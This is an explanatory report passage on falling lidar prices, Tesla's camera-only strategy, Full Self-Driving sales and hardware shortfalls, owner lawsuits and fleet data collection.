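Hesai's average price per lidar fell by a quarter in a year, and RoboSense's halved from about 2,700 yuan in the first half of 2025. Both averages include lidars for lawnmowers, delivery robots and other machines as well as cars. RoboSense's filing allows a rough estimate for cars alone. Robots brought in "nearly half" of its product revenue, so its 436,600 car lidars brought in slightly more than half, or at least 1,097 yuan each. Chinese carmakers were therefore paying RoboSense a little over $160 per lidar. The price has probably fallen since, because RoboSense's total third-quarter revenue was only 1,169 yuan per lidar sold.

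### One forward unit or an all-round set

A $200 car lidar does a different job from the lidars on a Waymo. The car unit usually sits above the windscreen and covers about 120 degrees ahead, which is enough to spot a stopped lorry on a motorway. A robotaxi has no driver to check the sides and rear, so it needs to measure distance in every direction. Slides Waymo presented in 2024 show one long-range lidar with a 360-degree view and four short-range units around the edge of the car. The short-range units cover the area close to the bodywork, where a roof sensor can't see a small child.

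The price of the long-range unit is not public, so five times $200, or $1,000, is only a lower limit for the price of Waymo's set. The gap need not be large, since MacroPolo estimated that each lidar on Baidu's RT6, a Chinese robotaxi, cost about $276. Hesai, citing the French research firm Yole Group, says it had 62 per cent of the robotaxi lidar market in 2025, so the same company now leads in both kinds.

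Private cars are also getting more lidars. Hesai's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) mention that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto now also offers up to four Hesai lidars on the L6, a car in the 250,000-yuan class. At Hesai's average price, four cost about $800, or 2 per cent of the car's price. Private buyers can therefore already get the cheapest version of an all-round set, although Li Auto's cars still need a driver.

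### How orders lower the price

A lidar maker spends heavily before it ships anything. It has to design chips, build a production line and prove to carmakers that the sensor will survive years of heat and vibration. If these fixed costs come to *F*, each unit costs *v* in parts and labour, and the maker sells *Q* units, the average cost is

*v* + *F* / *Q*.

Hesai spent $37.9 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, or $52 for each lidar it shipped. Velodyne sold just over 4,900 sensors in a record quarter at the end of 2021 (Velodyne, 2022). At that volume, Hesai's research budget would have come to about $7,700 a sensor. The comparison is slightly unfair because part of Hesai's budget now goes to robot parts, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. Hesai ships about 67,000 lidars every nine days, roughly as many as Velodyne had shipped in its whole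 history.

Higher volume also lowers *v*. A company that sells hundreds of thousands of units can afford to replace bought components with its own chips and to automate production. In November, RoboSense opened a line in Shenzhen that can make 500,000 lidars a year and needs six operators at final assembly (RoboSense, 2026).

The lower price then brings in new buyers. In 2024 about 24 per cent of Chinese electric cars and plug-in hybrids had lidar. Hesai's chief executive, David Li, told Reuters that halving the price would make lidar attractive for cars below 150,000 yuan and raise the share of more expensive cars with lidar to about 40 per cent. Two years later Hesai has an order from Wuling, a maker of cheap, high-volume cars.

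Cutting prices benefits a lidar supplier only if sales grow enough to offset the lower price. Hesai's average price fell by 25 per cent and its shipments rose by 65 per cent, so its lidar product revenue grew by 23 per cent and its operating profit from lidar by 88 per cent. RoboSense halved its average price and sold 2.7 times as many lidars, but still lost 160 million yuan in six months. Its gross margin fell from 25.9 to 21.8 per cent, partly because the AI boom had pushed up component prices. RoboSense's prices therefore do not yet cover all its costs, and its buyers cannot count on another halving.

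Suppliers also depend on how many cars their customers sell. 刘 (2026) reports in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* that several carmakers cut their sales targets during 2026, which held back Hesai's car lidar shipments. Hesai's third-quarter revenue was 1.07 billion yuan, short of its forecast of at least 1.1 billion. Even so, RoboSense expects to sell more than a million lidars in the fourth quarter, according to 白 (2026) in *速腾聚创前三季度机器人激光雷达销量增长423%*.

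### Why Luminar failed

Luminar, founded in the United States in 2012, was for several years the best-known Western supplier of lidar for private cars. Its lasers used a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, while most rivals used 905. The longer wavelength is safer for the eye, so the laser can be more powerful and detect dark objects farther away. But silicon receivers can't detect light at that wavelength, so the sensor needs indium gallium arsenide, which is expensive. In 2023 Luminar's sensors sold for $500 to $1,000.

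Luminar, an American lidar company, went public in 2020 in a deal that valued it at about $3.4 billion. Its most important customer was Volvo, which made Luminar's sensor standard on the electric EX90. Volvo dropped it as standard equipment in November 2025, and Luminar filed for bankruptcy the next month, with debts of between $500 million and $1 billion. MicroVision, another American lidar company, bought Luminar's remaining assets for $33 million in February 2026.

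Chinese competition explains only part of Luminar's trouble. Its founder resigned in May 2025 after an ethics inquiry by the board, and the company was heavily in debt. Its bigger problem was that it had too few orders to bring its costs down. Hesai was already supplying a dozen Chinese carmakers in 2024, including BYD, while Luminar depended on one European firm and many development partnerships.

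An order from Tesla for one lidar per car would have given a Western supplier a volume comparable to that of Chinese suppliers. Tesla delivered 1.64 million cars in 2025, and Hesai shipped 1.83 million lidars in the first nine months of 2026. A buyer of Tesla's size influences the price of its parts, so its decision to do without lidar helped keep Western lidars expensive.

### What trade rules add to a Western buyer's price

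An import duty is the easiest trade barrier to price. A 25 per cent duty, the rate the United States put on many Chinese industrial goods from 2018, raises the price of a $200 lidar to $250. A 100 per cent duty would raise it to $400, still less than the $500 that Contrary Research gave for Luminar's. The rates have changed repeatedly and depend on where the sensor is made, so the duty may be lower on lidars from Hesai's plant in Thailand than on those from its plants in China.

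A ban would matter more, and building the lidar in Thailand does not change who owns the company. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department finalised a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. It bars automated-driving software from those countries starting in model year 2027, and hardware that connects a car to outside networks starting in model year 2030. The rule does not cover a lidar that only sends measurements to an American computer. The Pentagon put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies in 2024. Hesai denies any military ties, but a federal judge upheld the listing in July 2025. The listing restricts what the US military and its contractors can buy, but carmakers can still use Hesai's products.

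A carmaker still has to think about future rules, because it designs a lidar into the roof, wiring and software of a model it will sell for six or seven years. Suppose it builds 100,000 cars a year and can choose between a Chinese unit at $200 and a Western one at $500. The Chinese unit saves $30 million a year. If switching suppliers partway through the model's life would cost $100 million, an assumed figure, the Chinese unit saves money overall unless a ban forces the switch within about three years and four months. A manager who fears an earlier ban would choose the Western unit or leave lidar out.

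Many Western and Japanese brands avoid the problem by fitting Chinese lidar to cars they build in China. Volkswagen's order with Hesai covers its Chinese joint ventures, and Toyota buys through its venture with GAC. Hesai also has orders from Cadillac and an unnamed European carmaker, and its work with Mercedes-Benz on a Level 3 system is on schedule. American buyers have less choice. The price they can rely on is closer to what the remaining Western suppliers charge than to the $160 that RoboSense's Chinese customers pay.

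### The costs that Karpathy counted

In October 2022, Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's vision software team until that July, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that extra sensors look like an asset but can be a liability once a company counts their full cost. The company has to find a supplier and buy the part, which can hold up the production line and may fail and need replacing. One team has to write the firmware, the low-level software that runs the sensor, and another has to merge its readings with the car's other data.

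The sensor also complicates the data that a company uses to train its neural networks. Suppliers change their designs, so recordings from two versions of the same radar differ, and engineers have to track which car had which version. Karpathy put most weight on engineers' attention. A company has a limited number of good engineers, and he thought Tesla would make faster progress if all of them worked on cameras, which he considered the most informative sensor. Tesla had compared its system with and without the extra sensors, and he said that "the delta was not massive". He also expected other companies to drop lidar eventually.

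Sensors also need calibration. Merging a lidar's points with a camera's picture requires the exact position and angle of both sensors. At 100 metres, an error of half a degree moves an object sideways by almost 90 centimetres, enough to put a cyclist in the wrong lane. Calibration is a bigger problem for companies that sell their cars than for robotaxi operators, whose staff can clean and realign the sensors at a depot. A private car may go for years without an inspection, and a new windscreen or a knock in a car park can move a sensor slightly.

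The cost of the engineering team, by contrast, does not depend on the number of cars. Suppose that a sensor needs 100 engineers at $300,000 a year each, or $30 million a year. For Tesla, that is about $18 per car delivered in 2025. For Waymo, which had about 2,500 vehicles in February 2026, it is $12,000 per vehicle each year, nearly as much as the estimated price difference between the two companies' sensors. If money were the main issue, Waymo would have had more reason than Tesla to simplify.

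Production delays cost Tesla far more than they cost Waymo. At its 2025 rate Tesla delivered about 4,500 cars a day, so a missing part that stopped every factory for one day would delay about $190 million of sales. Karpathy's argument is strongest on these delays and on the staff attention a sensor takes up, which salaries do not measure. But he was defending a decision that his own team had carried out, and Tesla has not published the comparison behind it.

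Jesse Levinson of Zoox, a robotaxi developer, told Templeton of Brad Ideas that sensor fusion is hard but that engineers can solve it. Levinson accepts most of Karpathy's list but disagrees with him about whether fusion is worth the trouble. The answer depends on the product, because launching a driverless service earlier is worth far more than slightly improving a driver-assistance system.

Karpathy's forecast about lidar has not come true for Waymo, whose newest vehicle still has four lidars. Nikkei Asia lists XPeng and Baidu among companies that have moved away from lidar. XPeng fits the forecast, but Baidu is a doubtful example because the Baidu RT6 that MacroPolo examined carries several.

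### What Tesla lost by removing sensors

Tesla applied Karpathy's argument to the cars it sold. From May 2021 it built the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without the forward radar. In October 2022 it began leaving out the ultrasonic sensors, which it had used for parking. In both cases it removed the hardware before the camera software could do the same work.

In cars without radar, Tesla limited Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, to 75 miles an hour, compared with 90 in cars with radar. It also required a longer gap to the car in front and delivered the cars with emergency lane-departure avoidance and Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner, switched off. Both features returned within months, and Tesla later raised the Autosteer limit to 80 and then 85 miles an hour. NHTSA stopped listing automatic emergency braking and three other safety features for the new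 cars until tests confirmed them, and *Consumer Reports* suspended its recommendation of the Model 3 for a few weeks.

The ultrasonic sensors took much longer to replace.

| Function lost in October 2022 | Camera version arrived | Months without it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance readings when parking | March 2023 | About 5 |
| Autopark | March 2024 | About 17 |
| Smart Summon | September 2024 | About 23 |

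Autopark and Smart Summon belonged to software packages that cost thousands of dollars, so some owners waited up to two years for features they had already paid for. Tesla has not published how much it saved by removing the radar. If the part had cost $100 a car, an assumed round figure, leaving it out of the 1.3 million cars delivered in 2022 would have saved about $130 million, less than 0.2 per cent of Tesla's revenue that year. Tesla removed the radar during a worldwide chip shortage, when any part that needed chips could hold up production, and a steadier supply may have been worth more than the $100.

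Tesla's technical reason for removing radar was that it made driving worse. In a June 2021 talk, Karpathy showed cases in which the radar misread a bridge over the road as a possible obstacle and the car slowed down needlessly. Drivers kept complaining about needless braking after the change, and in February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints. Some of those cars still had radar, so the complaints don't prove that cameras were worse, but they show that removing the radar did not solve the problem.

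Sources conflict on whether Tesla later brought radar back, mostly because the hardware returned but is almost certainly not used for driving. Miller is right that radar returned, since Tesla began fitting a new, more detailed forward radar to the Model S and Model X in 2023. But these expensive models are a tiny part of Tesla's sales, and the Model 3 and Model Y did not get one. Musk wrote in August 2025 that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer, and Tesla describes its driving software as relying on cameras. Some newer Teslas also have a radar inside the cabin that detects passengers, such as a child left in the back seat, and has nothing to do with steering or braking.

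### When sensors disagree

In his 2025 post, Musk went further than Karpathy had. He argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe because they sometimes contradict the cameras, leaving it unclear which sensor the car should rely on.

Adding a second sensor can make a car worse in one respect, however the car combines the two sensors' reports. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 per cent of obstacles and each report an obstacle that isn't there 1 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the car brakes when either sensor reports something, it misses only 0.01 per cent of obstacles, but false alarms nearly double to 1.99 per cent. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent, but missed obstacles rise to 1.99 per cent. The Tesla that hit a white trailer in 2016 braked only when its camera and radar agreed. Ferreira and Fallahi's scoring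 method leaves out this trade-off, because it credits each added sensor with more detections and doesn't penalize false alarms.

Software doesn't have to choose between these two rules, though. It can weigh each sensor by how reliable it is in the conditions of the moment. In terms of odds,

odds of an obstacle after both readings = odds before × *L*(camera) × *L*(lidar),

where *L* is the probability of a sensor's reading if an obstacle is there, divided by its probability if the road is clear.

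Suppose the lidar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, and the odds of an obstacle were 1 to 100 beforehand. If the lidar detects 95 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, its report multiplies the odds by 95. In daylight the camera misses only 2 per cent of obstacles, so its failure to report one is strong evidence of a clear road, and the probability of an obstacle is about 2 per cent. At night, if the camera misses 40 per cent of pedestrians in dark clothes, its failure to report one is much weaker evidence, and the probability is 28 per cent. The car can carry on in the first case and slow down in the second. Which sensor to trust can't be decided in advance, and the answer to Musk's question depends on the light.

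The numbers in the example are invented, and the method works only if the company knows how often each sensor fails in each condition. The formula also ignores the possibility that sensors fail together. Measuring these failures takes a great deal of driving data and engineering time, so Karpathy's objection is stronger than Musk's. An all-camera car also has to resolve disagreements between its sensors, since its cameras' views overlap and one camera may be dirty or blinded.

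Much of Tesla's experience also came from a crude radar that could not distinguish a bridge from a lorry. Lidar measures height as well as distance, so it would not make that mistake. Musk offered one piece of evidence about Waymo, saying that conflicts between sensors were why its cars could not drive on highways. Less than three months later, in November 2025, Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in cars that still had lidar and radar.

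## Selling driving software before the car can drive itself

In October 2016 Tesla began selling software that was meant to let its cars drive themselves one day. Customers paid $5,000 for better driver assistance and another $3,000 for "Full Self-Driving Capability" (FSD), which did not exist yet. Ten years later, 1.74 million customers have paid for FSD, and it still requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla got its money early, but it also made promises about its hardware that would be expensive to withdraw.

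### How the sale works

Every Tesla has the cameras and the driving computer, and the software arrives over the internet, so an owner can start paying for FSD years after buying the car. The price of the car has already covered the hardware, so each additional FSD customer costs Tesla very little.

Tesla can sell driving software that is not yet good enough to work alone because the owner who buys it also supervises it. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 2,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has to step in six times, and may accept that in exchange for an easier commute. A driverless fleet of 2,500 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would make 62,500 such mistakes with nobody at the wheel to correct them, so its operator could not use the same software.

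The owner also does the job of a backup sensor, so lidar would add less to this product than to a driverless one.

The last step, which Tesla has been promising since 2016, is a software update that removes the need for a driver. Musk said on the company's October 2025 earnings call that millions of cars would "with a software update, become Full Self-Driving cars", according to a transcript published by VectorShift. In April 2019, he told investors that owners would be able to send their cars out to earn fares, and that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

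Tesla's current plan is later and more limited. On the October 2026 earnings call, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said he expected the first customer cars to be able to join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027 (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*). These cars will have to connect to Tesla's fleet-management system and stay inside its mapped zones. If Tesla keeps to that date, its first FSD customers will have waited more than ten years.

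### What owners pay, and how many do

Tesla raised the one-off price as the software improved, to $10,000 in 2020 and $15,000 in September 2022, then cut it to $12,000 in 2023 and $8,000 in April 2024. It began offering monthly subscriptions at $199 in July 2021 and cut the price to $99 in April 2024. Musk has said the subscription price will rise as the software gets better.

Some owners can recover some or all of the fee through lower insurance premiums. In six US states, Tesla sells car insurance with premiums that depend on a driving score, and it gives every mile driven on FSD the top score of 100. According to Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), the insurance saving can sometimes exceed the monthly price of FSD.

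Tesla stopped selling FSD for a one-time payment in the United States after February 14, 2026, leaving only the subscription. The news site Tesla Oracle reported that Tesla then set deadlines for the same change in Europe. Tesla still offers the one-time payment in China.

At 10 per cent interest, a customer would have to subscribe at $99 a month for about eleven years before the payments were worth as much to Tesla as $8,000 upfront. Tesla gave up the upfront cash for a price that many more owners will try. Switching to subscriptions also limits what Tesla owes its customers, although the company has not given this as a reason. Someone who paid $8,000 was paying in advance for a car that would eventually drive itself, while a subscriber buys one month of the present software and can cancel if the next version disappoints.

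The number of customers has grown quickly since the change, according to Tesla's quarterly updates and its third-quarter results.

| Quarter | Active FSD subscriptions | Added in the quarter | Share of all Teslas delivered to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.85 million | | 11% |
| Q2 2025 | 0.95 million | 0.10 million | 12% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 million | 0.09 million | 12% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 million | 0.06 million | 12% |
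| Q1 2026 | 1.28 million | 0.18 million | 14% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 million | 0.20 million | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 million | 0.26 million | 17% |

These totals include both upfront buyers and monthly subscribers and, according to a footnote in the updates, leave out free trials. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in January 2026 that nearly 70 per cent of the 1.1 million had paid upfront, or about 770,000 people.

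A revenue figure from the following summer is consistent with this. Stumpf, in *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers*, puts FSD's monthly revenue at more than $65 million. At $99 each, that is about 660,000 monthly subscribers. The other 820,000 or so of the 1.48 million FSD customers would have paid once. This split is rough because some subscribers may pay less than $99. But if the number of upfront buyers has hardly changed since, monthly subscribers passed 900,000 in the third quarter and became the majority.

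More than three quarters of buyers of new Teslas in North America now start paying for FSD, but Tesla's updates don't include how many later stop. Approvals abroad have also added customers. FSD is now available in nine EU countries, where it has more than 100,000 users.

Subscriptions contribute much more to Tesla's profit than to its revenue. At $65 million a month, they brought in about $195 million in the second quarter of 2026, under 1 per cent of Tesla's automotive revenue of $20.5 billion. Software costs little to provide once it is written, so without subscriptions Tesla might have lost about half of its $398 million operating profit that quarter. Tesla also needs to replace its income from regulatory credits, which it sells to carmakers that miss emissions targets. Those brought in $113 million in the third quarter, 73 per cent less than a year earlier.

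### Cash first, revenue later

Tesla counts a subscriber's $99 as revenue in the month it provides the service. When a customer pays upfront, Tesla receives all the cash but may count as revenue only the part that pays for features it has already delivered. It records the rest on its balance sheet as deferred revenue, a liability because Tesla still owes the customer something in return.

If a customer pays $8,000 and Tesla judges that $5,000 of it is for features that already work, Tesla receives $8,000 in cash, reports $5,000 as revenue and records the other $3,000 as a liability. When it releases a missing feature worth $1,000, it reports another $1,000 of revenue and reduces the liability by the same amount, although the customer pays nothing more.

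These releases can noticeably improve a quarter's results. Tesla recognised $324 million in revenue in the last quarter of 2022, after it opened FSD to every buyer in North America. In the third quarter of 2024 it recognised another $326 million, equal to about 12 per cent of that quarter's operating profit, largely for the return of Smart Summon and for bringing FSD to the Cybertruck.

Tesla's 2024 annual report lists about $3.6 billion in deferred revenue, but only part of that is for Full Self-Driving (FSD). The rest is for internet access, free charging and future software updates. Tesla has already recognized as revenue much of what customers paid upfront for FSD, so the deferred balance would not be enough to refund them in full.

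### The promise of October 2016

In October 2016, Tesla announced that all its new cars, including those whose buyers had not paid for the software, would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" at a level of safety substantially above a human driver's. Its order page described a car that could drive itself "in almost all circumstances".

Tesla warned that the date depended on software testing and regulators' approval, but the warning did not mention the hardware. A customer who complains that the software is late therefore has a weaker case than one who can show that the car lacks a necessary part.

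In 2019 Tesla began to describe FSD on its order page as a list of features, with a notice that they required supervision and did not make the car autonomous. So customers who bought it from 2016 to early 2019 have the clearest written promise. Later buyers can still cite Musk's statements and Tesla's website, which repeated the claim about hardware for years.

### Computers that were not enough

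So far the computer is the part that has fallen short. Leaving out lidar adds to the processing it must do, because a camera-only car has to calculate the distances that a lidar would measure directly.

| Computer | Years fitted | What Tesla told FSD buyers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2 and 2.5 | Late 2016 to early 2019 | Free replacement with Hardware 3 | Tesla fitted the replacement, which has also proved too weak |
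| Hardware 3 | 2019 to early 2024 | In January 2025, that Tesla would have to replace it | No replacement; an offer to move FSD to a new car |
| AI4 | From 2023 | That it will support driverless operation | Driver still required; first driverless customer cars expected around mid-2027 |

Tesla replaced Hardware 2 for free only for owners who had bought FSD. When subscriptions began in 2021, other owners of Hardware 2 cars had to pay $1,500 for the new computer before they could subscribe, though the 2016 announcement had covered their cars too. After complaints, Tesla cut the charge to $1,000.

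Hardware 3 is a far bigger problem, because about 4 million cars have it. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of owners who had bought FSD. He said this would be "painful and difficult" and that he was glad not many people had bought it. In April 2026 he conceded that Hardware 3 could not run FSD without supervision.

Musk gave a new reason at the shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026. 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) reports that Hardware 3 has about one-eighth of AI4's effective memory bandwidth, although Tesla designed it to have a third. Musk blamed a component design that Tesla licensed from a company he did not name, and said the shortfall looked like a hardware defect.

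Memory bandwidth is how fast a processor can fetch the numbers that make up a neural network. Tesla had advertised 68 gigabytes a second for each Hardware 3 chip, against 224 for AI4. An eighth of AI4's bandwidth would be 28 gigabytes a second, about 40 per cent of the speed advertised for Hardware 3. At that speed, if the software has to run its whole network 20 times a second, the network can be at most 1.4 gigabytes on Hardware 3, compared with 11.2 on AI4. The older cars run a reduced version of the software called v14 Lite, while AI4 cars in North America began receiving v15 in November.

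Musk promised these owners that they could transfer FSD to a new Tesla and get a discount on the car. He gave no amount, starting date or conditions (WinFuture, *Tesla*, 2026). According to Hale's *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* (2026), Tesla's website still said that the transfer programme had ended on March 31. The offer does not help owners who want to keep their cars, and it lets Tesla use what it owes them to sell them another vehicle.

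Tesla looks unlikely to fit the old cars with a new computer. WinFuture reports that Tesla has dropped the AI4.5 chip, which seemed best suited to a retrofit, and that the AI5 and AI6 chips use so much power that they could shorten a car's range. Six weeks before the meeting, a question about free upgrades ranked fifth among those shareholders submitted for the October earnings call. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla passed over it and answered lower-ranked questions.

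Replacing the computers would cost Tesla a moderate amount. WinFuture cites an estimate that only about 300,000 owners of Hardware 3 cars bought FSD. Assuming each replacement cost $2,000 including labour, the total would be $600 million. Refunding the same owners $8,000 each would cost $2.4 billion.

### Claims from owners

In 2018, Tesla agreed to pay about $5 million to settle a class action by customers who had bought its $5,000 driver-assistance package in 2016 and 2017 and waited months for its features. Most were due no more than a few hundred dollars.

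The current claims are larger. WinFuture reports that a group organised in the Netherlands has about 9,500 verified members from 42 countries, who want refunds for FSD and compensation for the lower value of their cars. In Austria, two groups of lawyers are preparing to sue on behalf of buyers who paid several thousand euros for autonomous driving, according to News.at's *Österreichische Anwälte wollen Tesla klagen* (2026). An Australian class action covers self-driving claims, needless braking and battery range. The parties were still exchanging evidence in August 2026 and had not settled, according to a later revision of Levine's *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025).

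Musk's explanation of December 3, that the chip runs at 40 per cent of its advertised speed, may help the owners. Tesla had previously said that driverless operation needed more computing power than it had expected. Courts tend to treat a mistaken forecast like that differently from a defect in a product the customer already has, such as a slow chip. Musk did not say when Tesla found out about the fault, and a court would want to know whether the company was still selling these cars at the time.

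The case that bears most directly on sensors is in California, where a federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed drivers in August 2025 to sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. One question she considered common to all of them was whether the cars lacked the sensors needed for a high level of automation. If Musk said publicly that Tesla needed lidar, the owners' lawyers could quote him in court. US rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a later improvement to prove that an earlier design was defective, so adding lidar to a new model without comment would be less legally risky for Tesla than explaining why it was added.

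### What a change of mind about lidar would cost

A shortage of computing power affects one generation of cars at a time, but if Tesla conceded that driverless operation required lidar, it would be admitting that every car it has made since 2016, including those it is selling today, lacks a necessary part.

Refunds would be the simplest remedy. Returning an average of $8,000 to each of about 800,000 upfront buyers would cost $6.4 billion, about a year and a half of Tesla's operating profit at the 2025 rate. Adding lidar to a finished car would require changes to the roof or windscreen, new wiring, calibration and probably a new computer. At an assumed $3,000 a car, retrofits would cost $2.4 billion for the 800,000 buyers, less than refunds, but about $31 billion for all 10.2 million Teslas.

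Tesla could afford the refunds, since it had $45.4 billion in cash and investments at the end of September. Its shareholders could lose far more if investors reacted badly. At the October 21 share price, Tesla was worth about $1.25 trillion, much of it based on driverless cars it has yet to sell or operate in large numbers. A 1 per cent fall would cost shareholders $12.5 billion, nearly twice the cost of the refunds.

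The idea that these sums influence Tesla's choice of sensors is an inference. Tesla does not cite refunds or retrofits in its filings as a reason for leaving out lidar, and Musk's stated reasons are about cost and safety. In October 2015, a year before Tesla first sold FSD, he said that cameras and perhaps one forward radar would be enough and that lidar did not make sense in a car. The promise therefore can't explain why Tesla chose cameras, but it may help explain why Tesla has not reconsidered as the price of lidar has fallen to about $200.

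Hardware 3 is evidence against even that weaker claim. Musk has admitted twice that about 4 million cars cannot do what Tesla said they would, and the company has so far neither refunded their owners as a group nor replaced their computers. If a similar admission about lidar cost Tesla as little, fear of making it would be a poor reason to keep a worse set of sensors. But Tesla may still expect courts to make it pay for Hardware 3, and until they rule, nobody knows how much its 2016 promise will cost.

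### Musk's pay

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give Musk about 424 million shares over ten years. It has twelve parts of roughly 35 million shares each. To earn one, Musk has to reach a target for Tesla's market value, starting at $2 trillion, and also one operational target. Eight of the operational targets are for profit. The other four count products:

- 20 million vehicles delivered
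- 10 million active FSD subscriptions
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation
- 1 million humanoid robots delivered

According to a footnote to its subscription figures, Tesla counts subscriptions the same way Musk's pay award does. Customers of supervised FSD already qualify, so Musk can reach the award's target of 10 million without any privately owned car driving itself. Ending one-off sales did not change what counts, but a $99 subscription brings in customers who would not have paid $8,000.

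At the third quarter's pace of 260,000 new customers, going from 1.74 million to 10 million would take about eight years, most of the award's ten. If the total keeps growing by 67 per cent a year, it would take about three and a half years.

The target rewards Musk for putting FSD in as many cars as possible, and the cheapest way to do that is to sell it to owners of Teslas already on the road. Those cars have no lidar, so only new cars could run a better version that required it. Even if three in four buyers of the new cars subscribed, Tesla would have to deliver 13.3 million of them to reach 10 million subscriptions, which would take eight years at its 2025 volume. Lidar could help Musk meet the robotaxi target, however, if it allowed driverless service in more places sooner.

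None of the award's targets involves sensors. Tesla chose cameras nine years before the award, and Musk's previous award, from 2018, had targets for market value, revenue and profit but none for FSD. At most, the new award strengthens Tesla's existing preference for cameras.

### The case for reaching millions of cars

Tesla responds that an imperfect system on millions of cars prevents more harm than an excellent one on a few thousand. Musk made an early version of this argument in his July 2016 company plan, *Master Plan, Part Deux*. He wrote that driver assistance, used correctly, was already safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or legal liability. At the December 2026 shareholder meeting, he said that FSD might save a million lives a year, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026).

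The arithmetic behind the argument is sound. The number of crashes a system prevents is

miles driven with the system × crashes per mile without it × the fraction it prevents.

If Tesla's 1.74 million customers each drove 12,000 miles a year and used FSD for half of them, FSD would cover 10.4 billion miles a year. The 2,500 cars Waymo had in February 2026 would cover 125 million at 50,000 miles each. If Waymo's cars prevented 80 per cent of crashes on their miles, FSD would have to prevent only about 1 per cent on its miles to prevent as many crashes, assuming equally dangerous roads.

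But a small change in safety across many cars can also add up to a lot of harm. If some owners stop paying attention and FSD makes driving 1 per cent more dangerous, the extra crashes cancel out all those Waymo prevents. The case therefore depends on whether owners supervising FSD are safer than owners driving without it, compared on the same roads in the same conditions.

Tesla's 10 million cars could not save the million lives a year that Musk cites. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, and Teslas make up less than 1 per cent of the world's vehicles. If they accounted for a proportionate share of these deaths, eliminating that share would save around 8,000 people a year. Saving a million would require other carmakers to adopt the system, or Teslas to replace most of the world's cars.

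The argument also assumes that the whole fleet can get the same version of the software, which is no longer true. Tesla says that v15 handles safety-critical situations 25 times better than the previous version, but the 4 million cars with Hardware 3, nearly two-fifths of all Teslas ever delivered, don't have it.

The argument justifies leaving out a sensor set as expensive as Waymo's, but not a single $200 lidar, which Tesla could fit to new cars without giving up its scale. Existing Tesla owners would gain nothing from that, and they are the customers covered by the company's 2016 promise.

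## Customers' cars as a source of training data

Tesla trains its neural networks on recordings from customers' cars, which gives it another reason to prefer sensors that it can afford to put on every car. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* (2021), Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell University, said that cameras are "dirt cheap compared to lidar", so if Tesla sells 500,000 cars, all of them collect data for it.

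### What a mile of data costs

A company that doesn't sell cars has to pay for the miles it drives to collect data. In *To Lidar or Not To Lidar*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out that a robotaxi developer needs a trained, paid safety driver in each car until its system is very capable. At an assumed $40 an hour and 25 miles an hour, the driver costs $1.60 a mile. Waymo's extra sensors add about 6.5 cents a mile, so leaving them out would save little during development. A Tesla's cameras cost perhaps $400 and last about 144,000 miles, or 0.3 cents a mile, and the buyer pays for them as part of the car.

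According to BloombergNEF, Tesla put Autopilot hardware in every car it built from October 2014 and soon had more than 1.3 billion miles of data. It could not have afforded to do the same with lidar. In *Self-Driving Cars*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers the industry, guessed that a lidar cost around $50,000 in 2016 and that only 10 to 30 per cent of buyers paid for Tesla's software. At 20 per cent, each paying customer would have had to contribute $250,000 to put lidar in every car.

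Lee also thinks Tesla can collect data from cars whose owners have never bought FSD. If so, the cameras on those cars benefit Tesla even without subscription revenue.

### Tesla's retraining cycle

Miller reports that Karpathy called Tesla's method a "data engine". Engineers first find a situation that the network handles badly, such as a bicycle strapped to the back of a car, which the network may mistake for a separate cyclist. They then send customers' cars a trigger, a small program that detects similar scenes. Other triggers use "shadow mode", in which the software works out what it would do while a person drives. When its choice differs greatly from the driver's, the moment is worth saving.

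The car stores a short clip and uploads it later, usually over Wi-Fi. People or software then label the clip by marking where each vehicle, pedestrian and lane line is. Unlike the car, labelling software can look at later frames. If a van disappears behind a lorry and comes out the other side, the software can work out where the van was in between. Engineers add the labelled clips to the training set, retrain the network and test it in shadow mode. Then they send it to customers' cars and repeat the process with clips of its mistakes.

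Tesla used this method to replace its radar. In his June 2021 talk, Karpathy described seven rounds of collection with 221 triggers, which produced a million clips of about ten seconds each. The labels came from people and from the radar that Tesla was about to remove. The clips total about 2,800 hours of driving, a small fraction of the more than a billion miles that Teslas had covered on Autopilot by 2019.

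Since March 2024 Tesla has used a single network that turns video directly into driving commands. Such a network can learn from the driver's steering and pedal inputs, so nobody has to label every object. Choosing the clips still matters, because the network will copy bad driving as readily as good.

### Miles driven and miles recorded

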